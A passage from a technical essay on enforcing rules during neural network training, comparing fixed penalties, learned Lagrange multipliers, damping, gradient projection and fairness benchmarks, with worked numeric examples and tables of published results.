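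Suppose the allowed gap is 0.05, η is 0.5 and λ starts at zero. If the model's gap is 0.12, 0.09 and then 0.03 at three successive updates, the multiplier changes as follows:

| Update | Gap | Gap − 0.05 | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.07 | +0.035 | 0.035 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.04 | +0.020 | 0.055 |
| 3 | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.010 | 0.045 |

At the second update, the gap has narrowed but is still over the limit, so λ continues to rise. At the third, the gap is below the limit, so λ falls and the task loss has more influence on the next steps. λ settles only when the gap equals the limit of 0.05, or when λ is zero and the gap is smaller than that. If λ never stops growing, it often means that the model can't satisfy the constraint.

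The multiplier's update uses the value of R but not its gradient. An engineer can therefore update λ using the real gap, found by counting decisions, while the parameters follow the gradient of a surrogate. This addresses part of the problem with surrogates for group rates, because λ keeps rising as long as the counted gap is too large, even if the surrogate is already small.

If the term is one-sided and ε = 0, however, R is never negative, so λ can rise but never fall. To let λ fall, the engineer has to allow a small violation by setting ε above zero, or use a quantity that is negative when the model satisfies the constraint with room to spare.

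### Searching for a weight

Ramirez and colleagues measured how much work it takes to find a fixed weight by trial and error. They repeated an experiment by Gallego-Posada and colleagues in which a small network for MNIST digits could use at most 50% of its connections. The weight, λ, multiplied the share of connections in use. They began with one weight that was too small and one that was too large, then repeatedly tried the geometric mean of the two weights whose results had come closest to the target from either side.

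| Run | λ | Connections in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

The seventh run came within one percentage point of the target, the margin they had decided to accept. Gallego-Posada and colleagues had found that a constrained method could reach the target in one run. Each run took about eight minutes, so the search took roughly an hour. That hardly matters for MNIST, but it would matter to need several runs of a model that takes weeks to train. The search did succeed, so on this network the objection to fixed weights is the time it takes to find a suitable one. *Position* also argues that overshooting the target harms performance, but this test showed little sign of that, since training accuracy was at least 99.96% in all seven runs.

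In a second test, the rule conflicted with accuracy. A linear classifier had to separate 400 points, 200 in each class, while giving one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. Ramirez and colleagues tried the same 20 numbers, from 0 to 100, first as fixed weights and then as step sizes for the multiplier.

| Training | Average probability | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 50.0% | 99.75% |
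| λ = 1 | 54.2% | 99.5% |
| λ = 2.15 | 75.0% | 74.0% |
| λ = 4.6 | 88.9% | 50.25% |
| Lagrangian method, 15 of the 20 step sizes | 70.0% | 84.25% |

None of the 20 fixed weights came within a point of 70%. The five step sizes that missed were the smallest, with which the multiplier grew too slowly. (One of them was zero, which turns the method off.)

The difference between 84% and 74% accuracy is easy to misread, because the less accurate model overshot the target by five points. The successful Lagrangian runs ended with a multiplier of about 1.83, between the neighbouring grid weights of 1 and 2.15. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a finer search may well find a suitable weight there. The test is better evidence of how precisely an engineer has to choose the step size or the fixed weight. Any step size on the grid from about 0.002 to 100 worked, but a fixed weight would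 have had to be close to 1.83, a value nobody knew before the Lagrangian runs.

The Lagrangian method took only 5.2% longer on the linear classifier and 1.6% longer on the MNIST network, differences not much larger than the variation between repeated runs. It also solved the cosine problem at all eight limits tested, from 0.1 to 0.8, but only after damping stopped the multiplier from oscillating.

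### A level that other people can check

A stated limit also makes the engineer more accountable. Anyone with the model's decisions and the group labels can check whether the gap is at most 0.05, and relaxing the limit to 0.08 visibly changes what is being claimed. With only a penalty weight, reducing it from 2 to 1.5 might widen the gap just as much but would look like routine tuning. *Position* gives the example of a language model that is supposed to produce no unsafe responses. With a lower weight, it might produce a few in return for a modest gain in helpfulness, and the formulation would contain no record that anyone had agreed to the exchange.

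The people who state rules are also more likely to understand a limit than a weight. *Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach* considers networks that hide a watermark in medical X-rays, where too much distortion could affect a diagnosis. Engineers usually control the distortion through a weight with no clear meaning. The paper replaces this weight with a minimum signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. A hospital could set its own minimum, since the ratio is a standard measure of image quality.

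This is a strong argument for stating a limit, but a weaker one for any particular way of training. An engineer could agree on a limit of 0.05 with the official, train with a fixed penalty, measure the gap afterwards and reject the model if the gap is too wide. A limit in a configuration file that no outsider reads is also as easy to relax quietly as a weight. The main advantage of the constrained formulation is that someone must choose ε before training can start, so the engineer can't skip discussing the limit.

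### When a fixed penalty is enough

The official may want funding to rise with population, other things being equal, but have no view on how much violation is too much. Inventing an ε would then draw a sharper line between acceptable and unacceptable models than the official intended. Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties for preferences like this, for general regularisers such as weight decay, and for rough proxies with no meaningful threshold.

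Penalties are also simpler to use, since there is no second set of updates to debug, and a few trial runs often give an acceptable result. Ramirez and colleagues concede these points and acknowledge that constrained training can oscillate or diverge. Neither method ensures that a rule met on the training data will hold on new data.

Accounts of current practice differ. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) says constrained optimisation algorithms are rarely used to train networks because constrained problems are much harder at that scale. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025), by Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, calls simultaneous updates of parameters and Lagrange multipliers a dominant method for constrained deep learning. Both can be right if most engineers who want a rule add a penalty, and most of those who write a constraint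 instead use these simultaneous updates.

### Medical images, where simple penalties won

Some of the best-known evidence for fixed penalties comes from image segmentation, in which a network marks the pixels that belong to an object. Labelling every pixel of a medical scan is slow, so researchers have tried to replace most of the labels with rules. In *Constrained-CNN Losses for Weakly Supervised Segmentation*, Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to find the left ventricle of the heart with only 0.1% of the usual pixel labels. They added a rule that the size V of the marked region had to be between a and b. The penalty had a fixed weight of 0.01 and was (V − a)² if the region was too small, (V − b)² if it was too large and zero otherwise.

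They compared this with a Lagrangian method from *Constrained Convolutional Neural Networks for Weakly Supervised Segmentation* (Pathak, Krähenbühl and Darrell, 2015). The scores below are Dice coefficients, which measure how much the marked region overlaps the true one, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Rule added to the partial labels | Fixed penalty | Lagrangian method |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the ventricle is present | 0.792 | 0.771 |
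| The same size bounds for every image with a ventricle | 0.800 | 0.785 |
| Separate size bounds for each image | 0.871 | 0.790 |

A network trained on the partial labels alone scored 0.150, and one trained on complete labels scored 0.887. The penalty therefore recovered nearly all the benefit of complete labels, at least when the bounds were tight (within 10% of the region's true size). The researchers took the true size from the complete labels; without those labels, an expert would have to estimate the bounds. The penalty did not measurably increase training time, while the Lagrangian method at least doubled it.

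The result is weaker evidence about learned multipliers than it appears, because Pathak and colleagues do not apply multipliers to the network's own output. They use them to construct an artificial segmentation that obeys the constraints, then train the network to imitate it. Kervadec and colleagues think this method performed worse because early mistakes in the artificial segmentations reinforced themselves. Their own penalty applies only outside the bounds a and b, so it is one of the penalties on excess that *Position* accepts.

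*Imposing Hard Constraints on Deep Networks* (Márquez-Neila, Salzmann and Fua, 2017) reports a similar result for a network that estimates a person's pose from a photograph. The constraints required matching left and right body parts, such as the forearms, to have equal lengths. The best fixed penalty slightly outperformed the best Lagrangian method. The Lagrangian methods were also 10 to 100 times slower and did not satisfy the constraints exactly, even on the training data.

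This method also differed from the simple updates above, because at every step it solved a large system of equations to find new multipliers for a small batch of images before moving to another. Correcting one batch could undo the correction to the previous one. Márquez-Neila and colleagues attribute the poor result to this forgetting, and they reproduced the erratic behaviour in an artificial problem with 200 slightly incompatible constraints. By contrast, a single multiplier that accumulates over many batches retains some information about earlier violations.

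Findings like these influenced later work, including *Constrained Domain Adaptation for Image Segmentation* (2021), in which Bateson, Dolz and colleagues used a fixed penalty to adapt networks from one type of scan to another. They cited the instability of Lagrangian training and the computation it requires.

### Energy networks, where learned multipliers won

In *Lagrangian Duality for Constrained Deep Learning*, Fioretto, Tran and colleagues (2020) trained networks to predict the cheapest way to run a power grid. To be useful, a prediction must satisfy many constraints, in different units, set by the laws of electricity and the limits of the equipment. They compared training on labels alone, adding the constraints with every weight fixed at 1, and adding them with learned multipliers. The table gives the error in the power flowing along the lines.

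| Grid | Labels only | All weights fixed at 1 | Learned multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 nodes | 27.2% | 0.20% | 0.06% |
| 118 nodes | 38.9% | 0.66% | 0.46% |
| 300 nodes | 125.5% | 26.9% | 1.14% |

Most of the improvement on the two smaller grids came from adding the constraints at all. On the largest grid, the learned multipliers mattered much more. For gas networks, fixing the weights at 1 could be worse than having no constraints. On a network of 24 pipes, fixed weights raised the error in predicted flow from 0.003% to 0.059%, while learned multipliers reduced it to 0.0007%.

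They also tested a monotonic rule on a network that predicts how much error a program makes when it stores its numbers with fewer digits. The predicted error must never rise as the precision increases. With 200 training examples, the average number of violations was 9.6 without the rule in the loss, 35.8 with a fixed weight of 1 and 7.4 with learned multipliers. With 1,000 examples, violations were rare even without the rule, and learned multipliers made no real difference. On bank-marketing data, learned multipliers reduced the gap in positive predictions between age groups from 45 to 12 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 82.6% to 81.4%. A fixed weight of 1 left the gap at 45 points and reduced accuracy to 77.4%.

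Nobody had tuned the weight of 1, however. *Universal Image Restoration via Internalized Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) has the same limitation. It found that fixed weights of 1 raised the main loss early in training and that learned multipliers didn't, but it tried no other positive weight. Both studies show that learned multipliers can outperform an arbitrary weight. The medical studies show that a suitable penalty can outperform an unusually complicated Lagrangian method. A fair test would compare a simple version of each approach, using the same number of training runs for both.

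Power grids have many constraints, which is still a good reason to expect multipliers to do well on them. An engineer can search for the weight on one constraint in seven runs. Ten constraints, with only five candidate values for each weight, give nearly ten million combinations, whereas the Lagrangian method adjusts all ten multipliers in the same run.

### Growing penalties and log barriers

Some older optimisation methods fall between a fixed weight and a learned multiplier. In one of these, the growing penalty, the engineer penalises the excess over the limit, trains for a while, increases the weight by a set factor and continues from the current parameters. The weight starts small enough for the model to learn the task and ends large enough for violations to raise the loss sharply. Because the weight follows a schedule, it doesn't fall when the model is below the limit, as a learned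 multiplier would.

*Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach* tested this on MNIST. The network had to classify each digit and also be able to reconstruct the image with an error of at most 0.01. The fixed weights applied to the whole reconstruction error, and the growing ones only to the part above 0.01. These are some of the results on the training data:

| Weight | Accuracy | Images within the limit | Average excess error |
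|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10 | 98.9% | 16.8% | 0.00084 |
| Fixed at 100 | 98.3% | 68.5% | 0.00015 |
| Fixed at 1,000 | 95.6% | 85.2% | 0.00005 |
| Growing from 100 to about 350 | 98.0% | 69.3% | 0.00010 |
| Growing from 100 to about 1,200 | 97.1% | 77.7% | 0.00006 |
| Growing from 100 to about 14,000 | 95.2% | 84.2% | 0.00003 |

The paper concludes that fixed weights are more delicate to tune, and the jump from 17% to 69% supports this. But growing weights did not give a clearly better balance between accuracy and the number of images within the limit. A fixed weight of 1,000 did slightly better on both than the fastest-growing weight. The growing weights mainly made the remaining violations smaller. The runs with growing weights also used a different penalty, which ignored errors below 0.01, so the test can't separate the effect of that change from the effect of the growth.

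A log barrier penalizes the model before it breaks the rule. It adds −(1/t) × log(ε − R) to the task loss, which rises towards infinity as the gap R approaches the limit ε from below. With ε = 0.05 and t = 10, the barrier's gradient with respect to R is 5 when R is 0.03 and 100 when R is 0.049. Raising t during training concentrates the penalty closer to the limit, so the barrier interferes less with the task. But the logarithm is undefined once R reaches ε, so training has to begin with a model that already obeys the rule.

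Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Deep Networks*, removed this requirement by replacing the curve near the limit with a straight line that continues past it. With t = 10, the line starts at a gap of 0.04 and has a constant slope of 10. In one test, a network had to find the darker of two circles from rules about its size and position, without any labelled pixels. The extended barrier reached a Dice score of 0.945, compared with 0.005 for an ordinary Lagrangian method with a multiplier for each image and constraint, and 0.798 for a version whose multipliers could only rise.

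That second version scored zero on prostate scans with a larger set of competing rules. Its multipliers kept growing as the rules conflicted, and one type averaged 350 million after 200 passes over the data. The ordinary Lagrangian method and the fixed penalty also scored zero, while the extended barrier scored 0.813. With only a size rule, all the methods worked to some degree, and the differences were much smaller. The ordinary Lagrangian method slowed training by almost 25%, far more than in *Position*, because it made an extra pass over the training images to update their multipliers.

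Using a separate multiplier for every place where a rule applies can cause trouble even when no rules compete. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* also fitted its rising curve with a separate multiplier at each of 200 points. Like the linear penalty, whose weight grew in response to the worst violation, this method removed every violation in only 2 of 100 runs. It left negative slopes at 2% of the places checked, more than three times as many as the penalty did. It has the same weakness as the penalty, because a multiplier tends to fall to zero where the curve already rises.

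The augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a squared penalty on violations to the multiplier term, removed every violation in 73 of the 100 runs. An engineer who wants to use multipliers for a rule that must hold everywhere along a curve would therefore do better to start with this version than with the plain updates. The paper's own method removed every violation in all 100 runs. It trains a second network whose output is always positive and pulls the slope of the curve towards that output, so the pull continues after the violations have gone. Its average error on the data, 0.096, was slightly higher than the penalty's.

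## Why is the combined loss hard to minimise?

Choosing a fixed weight or a multiplier determines what training should minimise, but gradient descent may still fail to minimise it. It can stall, oscillate, or satisfy one term at the expense of another. These failures have different causes, so a remedy for one may not fix the others.

### Two gradients in one step

Suppose a model has two parameters. At their current values, the gradient of the task loss L is (1, 0) and the gradient of the constraint term R is (−0.8, 0.6). Both gradients have length 1, but their first components have opposite signs. A small step with learning rate α changes each loss by −α times the dot product of that loss's gradient and the combined gradient.

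| λ | Combined gradient | Change in L | Change in R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.6, 0.3) | −0.6α | +0.3α |
| 1 | (0.2, 0.6) | −0.2α | −0.2α |
| 2 | (−0.6, 1.2) | +0.6α | −1.2α |

The task loss and the constraint violation both fall only if the constraint weight λ is between 0.8 and 1.25. Both fall at λ = 1, but the task loss rises at λ = 2 and the constraint violation rises at λ = 0.5.

*Per-Loss Adapters for Gradient Conflict in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) describes two terms as conflicting when the cosine of the angle between their gradients is negative. Here the cosine is −0.8. If it were zero or positive, a small step at any positive λ would lower both losses.

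The workable range for λ also depends on the units of R. If the engineer measures R in percentage points instead of fractions, its gradient becomes 100 times larger and the range shrinks to between 0.008 and 0.0125. *PDE-aware Optimizer for Physics-informed Neural Networks* (2025) describes different symptoms for the two problems. When gradients differ greatly in size, one term dominates and training enforces only some of the rules. When they point in conflicting directions, the updates oscillate or diverge, particularly early in training.

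However, gradients can also conflict because training has finished. When the toy funding model settles at its compromise, the task gradient and the weighted constraint gradient are exactly opposed. Conflict is more worrying when the losses are still high or fluctuating.

### When one term drowns out the other

The best evidence on gradient size comes from physics-informed neural networks, which engineers train to solve differential equations. One loss term measures how much the network's output violates the equation inside a region. Others measure how far the output is from known values at the region's boundary or at the starting time.

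Wang, Teng and Perdikaris (2020), in *Understanding and mitigating gradient pathologies in Physics-informed neural networks*, trained such a network on the Helmholtz equation, which describes waves. After 40,000 steps its error was still above 15%, and it fitted the boundary values poorly. When they plotted the gradients of each loss term separately, those of the boundary term were clustered around zero, while those of the equation term were much larger. Without boundary values the equation can have infinitely many solutions, so the network could satisfy it with a wrong one.

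They explain the imbalance with a simpler equation whose solution is sin(Cx). Differentiating this twice multiplies its magnitude by C², and squaring the error turns that into C⁴. Their upper bound on the equation term's gradient therefore grows with C⁴, while the bound for the boundary term does not. At C = 10 the factor is 10,000. Upper bounds alone don't prove an imbalance, but the imbalance also worsened in their experiments as C increased.

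Gradient balancing is the usual remedy. In the simplest version, the engineer sets λ so that the weighted constraint gradient is as long as the task gradient, and updates λ as the lengths change. If the task gradient has length 50 and the unweighted constraint gradient has length 0.1, λ is 500. Wang and colleagues used gradient statistics to adjust their weights during training. This method and a new network design together made predictions 50 to 100 times more accurate across a range of problems.

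Balancing suits physics because the true solution makes every term zero, so the best answer is the same for any positive weights. But if past decisions contradict the official's rule, λ determines how far the final model breaks the rule. Balancing sets λ from the lengths of the two gradients, without regard to how much violation the official would tolerate. An engineer using a multiplier can avoid this problem by scaling R and its limit ε by the same constant before training. This makes the gradients comparable without changing the rule, and the multiplier is still adjusted to meet the official's limit.

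A large weight can also slow training. Gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature of the loss. In the toy model with the squared penalty λw², the curvature is 1 + 2λ wherever the slope breaks the rule, so the learning rate must stay below 0.67 at λ = 1 and below about 0.01 at λ = 100. At a rate of 0.01, another parameter that affects only the task loss, with a curvature of 1, would need about 70 steps to halve its error. In practice, the loss typically diverges at the learning rate used before and barely moves at a safe one. *Mitigating Gradient Pathology in PINNs through Aligned Constraint* argues that adaptive weights do not fundamentally fix this kind of problem, and rewrites the loss terms instead.

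### Removing the conflicting part

Changing λ lengthens or shortens the constraint gradient but cannot turn it. Projection does turn it, by removing the part that works against the other loss. If g_L and g_R are the two gradients and their dot product is negative, the engineer replaces g_R with

g_R − (g_R · g_L / g_L · g_L) × g_L

In the example, this turns (−0.8, 0.6) into (0, 0.6), and a step along the projected gradient no longer affects the task loss to first order. Protecting only the task is not enough, because a step along the sum of the task gradient and the projected one, (1, 0.6), raises R by 0.44α. Projecting the task gradient in the same way gives (0.36, 0.48). A step along the sum of both projected gradients, (0.36, 1.08), lowers each loss by 0.36α. With both projected, a step lowers both losses for any positive λ, including the λ = 2 that failed before.

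Song and Lee (2024) tested projection on three language tasks in *An Analysis under a Unified Formulation of Learning Algorithms with Output Constraints*. In the first, a model judged whether one sentence follows from another, and its answers had to be consistent (if A contradicts B, then B contradicts A). The second was an artificial translation task whose output had to contain three times as many b's as the input. In the third, a model labelled the roles of words in a sentence, and no core role could appear twice for the same verb. The table gives the share of violations, averaged over ten runs, for comparable versions of each method.

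| Task | No rule | Fixed weight | Growing weight | Both gradients projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 20.8% | 2.3% | 20.2% | 1.2% |
| Artificial translation | 28.9% | 15.4% | 22.0% | 12.9% |
| Word roles | about 20% | 19.2% | 5.7% | 10.7% |

Song and Lee conclude that projection works best overall. The table only weakly supports this, since a fixed weight nearly matched projection on sentence pairs and a growing weight beat it on word roles. On the translation task, results varied so much between runs that the gap between 15.4% and 12.9% is weak evidence of a difference. Protecting only the main task left a violation rate of 13.9% on sentence pairs, which is consistent with the arithmetic above. Their projections also use a running average of past gradients, so a step can still conflict with the current gradients.

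Another weakness of projection is that most optimisers modify the gradient before applying it. Momentum adds in earlier steps, and Adam, the most common optimiser, also rescales the step for each parameter. *Gradient-Update Mismatch* (2026) gives an example with loss gradients of (1, 0) and (1, 1). Subtracting a small multiple of (1, −0.5) from the parameters lowers both losses. If the optimiser multiplies the first entry by 0.1 and the second by 10, the vector becomes (0.1, −5), and subtracting a small multiple of it raises the second loss.

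The paper measured how often final updates conflict with a loss in physics-informed networks, using a projection method that always produces a direction free of conflict. With plain gradient descent, the updates stayed free of conflict. With momentum, between 51% and 86% of the final updates conflicted with at least one loss, depending on the equation and the number of loss terms. With Adam, the range was 13% to 65%. Projecting the final update instead removed the conflicts and reduced the error in every setting, by a median of 42% with two loss terms and 62% with three. This projection makes training slower, and it accounts for only the immediate effect of a step, so it may reject updates that would help later.

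*Gradient Alignment in Physics-informed Neural Networks* suggests switching to an optimiser that uses the curvature of the loss, and favours one called SOAP. It reports that such optimisers reduce gradient conflict by themselves and consistently outperform Adam. In *Gradient-Update Mismatch*, however, the raw gradients conflicted on 25% to 68% of steps with SOAP and 23% to 81% with Adam, so the advantage may depend on the problem.

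### Rules that count decisions

A smooth surrogate for a decision rate can be too lenient or too strict. The engineer can detect either error by comparing the surrogate with the actual rate, counted from the model's decisions.

Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, develop the scheme mentioned in the previous section, in which the multiplier follows the counted gap while the parameters follow a surrogate. Let G be the counted gap between two regions, ε its limit, and S a smooth quantity that is never smaller than the real excess, G − ε. Training then pursues two goals at once:

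- the model's parameters change to lower λ₀L + λ₁S
- the weights change to raise λ₁(G − ε), with λ₀ + λ₁ = 1

Weight moves from the task to the constraint while the counted gap is too large, and moves back once the gap is below its limit. *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (2018) introduced this scheme.

Because the surrogate S is at least as large as the real excess, it cannot reach zero while the model still breaks the rule. This prevents the failure in which average scores match but decisions do not, but S tends to be too strict. Suppose the limit is 0.05, the counted gap is 0.04 and the surrogate estimate of the gap is 0.11. A multiplier updated from the surrogate would keep rising and reduce accuracy even though the model already meets the limit, whereas one updated from the counted gap can fall.

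The theory assumes a solver that can find nearly the best parameters at each round, which gradient descent on a neural network may not do. *Two-Player Games* also requires that some model satisfy the surrogate limits by some margin for its full guarantee to hold. The guarantee would not apply on the small dataset where Lohaus and colleagues found no such classifier.

The guaranteed solution is also a mixture of models, with one drawn at random for each decision. Cotter and colleagues show how to reduce the mixture to at most m + 1 models, where m is the number of constraints.

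The cosine example from the previous section shows why a mixture can help. With sin x limited to 0.5, the lowest cos x a single answer could reach was 0.866. Drawing x = 0 half the time and x = π/2 the other half also gives an average sin x of 0.5, but the average cos x is only 0.5. The mixture does better because the limit applies only to the average, so sin x can be 1 in half the draws.

An official may not accept this, because two identical proposals could get different decisions by chance. So Cotter and colleagues also train single models, which lack the guarantee. They note that in experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, single models generally did as well as mixtures on test data.

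### Few members in a batch

A training batch may contain very few members of a group. Suppose 5% of proposals come from the south, a batch holds 100 proposals, and the model recommends 40% of proposals in each region. With five southern proposals, the measured southern rate can only be a multiple of 20%. The standard error of the measured gap is about 22 percentage points, so one batch can't show whether the model meets a limit of 5 points. If only 1% of proposals came from the south, more than a third of batches would contain none, and the southern rate couldn't be calculated for those batches.

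Constraint terms often use the absolute size of the gap, so random errors in either direction look like violations and don't cancel out over many batches. In the example with 5% southern proposals, the true gap is zero, but the absolute gap measured in a batch averages about 18 points. A multiplier updated by comparing this measured gap with a limit of 5 points will keep rising even though the model satisfies the rule. Squaring the gap has a similar effect, because the average of a squared estimate is the true square plus the variance.

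The engineer can recognise this problem by computing the gap on the whole training set. If the gap is within the limit there but usually outside it in batches, the batch estimates are at fault. Another sign is that the multipliers fluctuate instead of settling, which *Position* attributes to noisy estimates.

Several changes help. The engineer can replace the absolute gap with two signed rules, one limiting north minus south and the other south minus north, each with its own multiplier. The errors then mostly cancel over successive updates, although preventing the multipliers from going below zero leaves a small upward bias. The engineer can also draw equal numbers from each group when estimating the constraint, as Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) did in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*. With 50 proposals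 from each region, the standard error falls from 22 points to about 10. Using a separate batch for the constraint keeps the mix of examples in the task loss unchanged.

For the multiplier's update, the engineer can also average the gap over many batches or the whole dataset without calculating more gradients. Cotter and colleagues generally prefer constraints that cover larger datasets, because small datasets increase the risk of overfitting and degenerate solutions. For squared terms, one method that Kliachkin and colleagues tested uses separate examples to estimate the violation and its gradient. The errors in the two estimates are then independent, so the product of the estimates is correct on average.

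### Multipliers that overshoot

Even with exact measurements, the model and its multiplier can oscillate. The multiplier accumulates past violations, so it is still high when the violation disappears, and it pushes the model well inside the limit. The task loss then dominates, the violation returns, and the multiplier starts to rise again too late to prevent it.

A one-parameter example shows this, with task loss −w and the rule w ≤ 0. The best allowed value is w = 0, where a multiplier of λ = 1 exactly balances the task loss. Both variables start at 1 and update together with a step size of 0.5. The damped version uses λ + w in place of λ when it updates w, so the update depends on the current violation as well as the accumulated one.

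| Step | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w, plain updates | 1.00 | −0.44 | −2.06 | −0.06 | 1.49 |
| w, damped updates | 1.00 | −0.56 | 0.00 | 0.18 | −0.10 |

The plain updates pass through the right answer and keep going, while the swings of the damped version shrink.

Engineers call the damped version proportional-integral (PI) control. The integral part is the accumulated violation, and the proportional part is the current violation. The squared penalty in the augmented Lagrangian method has the same effect. The gradient of the penalty (ρ/2) × (violation)², where ρ is a positive constant, is ρ times the violation times the gradient of R, so the penalty acts like adding ρ times the violation to the multiplier. In the table, ρ is 1.

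Damping can also let gradient descent settle at a point it would otherwise leave. In the cosine example, the combined loss has a maximum at the right answer, π/6, where its curvature is −1.155. The squared term adds 0.75ρ to the curvature, so any ρ above about 1.54 makes the point a local minimum. This is why the runs in *Position* solved the problem only with damping.

Damping adds another setting for the engineer to choose. A very large ρ also makes the loss sharply curved, so the learning rate must again be tiny.

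### Rules that no model can satisfy

If a multiplier keeps growing, the rules may contradict each other. In the earlier case, 60% of northern projects would succeed and 30% of southern ones. The official asks for the two regions' recommendation rates to be within 5 points of each other, and for each region's rate to be within 5 points of its success rate. The second rule requires a rate of at least 55% in the north and at most 35% in the south, a gap of at least 20 points. At least one multiplier will therefore keep rising, however the engineer changes the network.

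The same symptom can come from biased batch estimates or a surrogate with almost no gradient. One check is to drop the task loss and train only to reduce the violations, measured on the full dataset. If violations remain, the rules probably conflict, although training might also be stuck in a poor local minimum.

The engineer can then look for the smallest relaxation that makes the rules compatible by adding a slack s to every limit and minimising s. In the example, s is 5 points, which brings every limit to 10 points and lets the model recommend 50% in the north and 40% in the south. Cotter and colleagues describe the general form, which minimises a single number that must be at least as large as every violation. This method treats a point of violation as equally serious under every rule, so an official who disagrees would need to set a different slack for each rule.

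Some algorithms relax the limits automatically. At each step, Stochastic Ghost, a method in the benchmark by Kliachkin and colleagues, approximates the constraints with linear functions and looks for a direction that satisfies them. It loosens these approximate constraints so that such a direction always exists. Training can therefore continue, but someone still has to compare the final violations with the limits the official set.

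The way an engineer writes a constraint's slack can create a loophole. Cotter and colleagues consider a rule that each group's false positive rate may be at most 125% of the overall rate. If the overall rate is 8%, a group's rate may be 2 points higher, but if the overall rate is 12%, it may be 3 points higher. Training can therefore loosen the rule by raising the overall false positive rate. Cotter and colleagues found that a fixed allowance in percentage points tends to give more reasonable solutions.

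### A comparison on census data

In their benchmark, Kliachkin and colleagues tested how well constrained training works when several of these difficulties occur at once. They trained a small network to predict whether people in Oklahoma earned more than $50,000, using US Census data on 17,917 people. The constraint allowed the average loss for white people to differ from the average loss for everyone else by at most 0.005. They removed race from the inputs, tuned each method on separate validation data, and ran each method ten times.

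They compared four constrained methods:

- the augmented Lagrangian method
- SSL-ALM, a smoothed version of it that discourages abrupt changes in the parameters
- Stochastic Ghost
- switching subgradient, which takes a step on the constraint when the violation is above a tolerance and a step on the task otherwise

The two baselines were ordinary training and training with a fixed penalty on the difference in accuracy between the groups. The gaps in the test results below are in percentage points and are twice the averages in the paper.

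| Method | Gap in positive predictions | Average gap among people with the same true label | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 19.6 | 31.0 | 20.9% |
| Fixed penalty | 18.2 | 28.2 | 21.1% |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 11.6 | 22.8 | 24.4% |
| SSL-ALM | 16.6 | 21.6 | 22.3% |
| Stochastic Ghost | 17.2 | 24.6 | 23.9% |
| Switching subgradient | 20.6 | 33.6 | 21.2% |

Kliachkin and colleagues conclude that the two augmented Lagrangian methods offer the best compromise. Both narrowed the gaps but lost some accuracy. On a third measure, whether a prediction is equally reliable for both groups, SSL-ALM reduced the gap from 12.2 to 9.2 points. The researchers write that the plain augmented Lagrangian also improved this measure, but their table lists a test gap of 44.2 points. The method's training gap was slightly smaller than the baseline's, so 44.2 may be a misprint.

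Part of the remaining unfairness comes from constraining the difference in average loss, which does not directly limit the difference in decisions. Switching subgradient kept the loss gap smallest, but its decision gaps were slightly wider than those of ordinary training. A model that predicts a 50% chance for everyone satisfies the constraint because its loss is 0.693 for both groups. Some settings of switching subgradient came close to this, with no measured violation and a validation loss of about 0.68, compared with 0.41 for ordinary training.

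The comparison with the fixed penalty is also not like-for-like, because the fixed penalty applies to a gap in accuracy rather than in loss. Its results were sensitive to its weight. Raising the weight from 2 to 3 cut the average violation on validation data from 0.012 to 0.004 but increased the loss from 0.42 to 0.54. The twelve settings tried for the augmented Lagrangian methods all gave losses between 0.42 and 0.46, with average violations between 0.007 and 0.028.

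A second experiment gives a fairer comparison because the fixed penalty applied to the same differences in loss as the constraints. The network predicted income in Virginia, and the constraints limited how far the average loss for each of five marital-status groups could be from the mean of the five. After tuning, the fixed penalty performed about as well as the constrained methods, but finding its weight took several preliminary runs, and the results depended heavily on that weight. SSL-ALM was the least sensitive to its settings. Kliachkin and colleagues also reviewed the theory and found no algorithm proven to converge when the network is not smooth and training has to estimate both the loss and the constraints from samples.

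## Does a rule that is met in training hold on new inputs?

Suppose training reaches the official's limit, and the funding model recommends northern and southern projects at rates within 5 points of each other. So far this holds only for past proposals. The rule can still fail on new ones for three reasons:

- The new proposals resemble the old ones, but the model met the rule through accidents of the old sample.
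- Training checked the rule at certain inputs, and the model breaks it between them.
- The new proposals differ from the old ones in kind or in mix.

More data of the same kind helps with failures caused by chance in which examples were sampled, and checking the rule at more points helps with inputs that fall between the ones already checked. Neither helps much when the proposals themselves change.

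### Overfitting a constraint

A model can overfit a rule about group rates just as it can overfit labels, because the measured rates depend on the sample. Suppose the training data contain 100 southern proposals, and the model recommends 30% of them and 40% of northern proposals. A flexible network can close the measured gap by learning to recognise ten more southern proposals from odd combinations of budget and postcode, and recommending those. New southern proposals don't share those oddities, so the model still recommends about 30% of them.

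A model can also meet the limit in training by chance, without memorising anything, and then break it on new inputs. With 100 southern proposals, the measured southern rate has a standard error of about 5 points. If the true gap is 8 points, a model has roughly a one in four chance of appearing to meet a 5-point limit, and training selects for models that appear to meet it. The Lagrangian method also tends to settle exactly at the limit, which leaves no room for error on new data. An engineer can allow for this by training to a tighter limit, such as 3 points, though this usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

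### Separate data for the multipliers

Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, proposed a more direct remedy. Engineers already choose settings such as the learning rate on validation data, and the researchers treat the multipliers in the same way:

1. Split the training data into two parts.
2. Update the model's parameters on one part, using the current multipliers.
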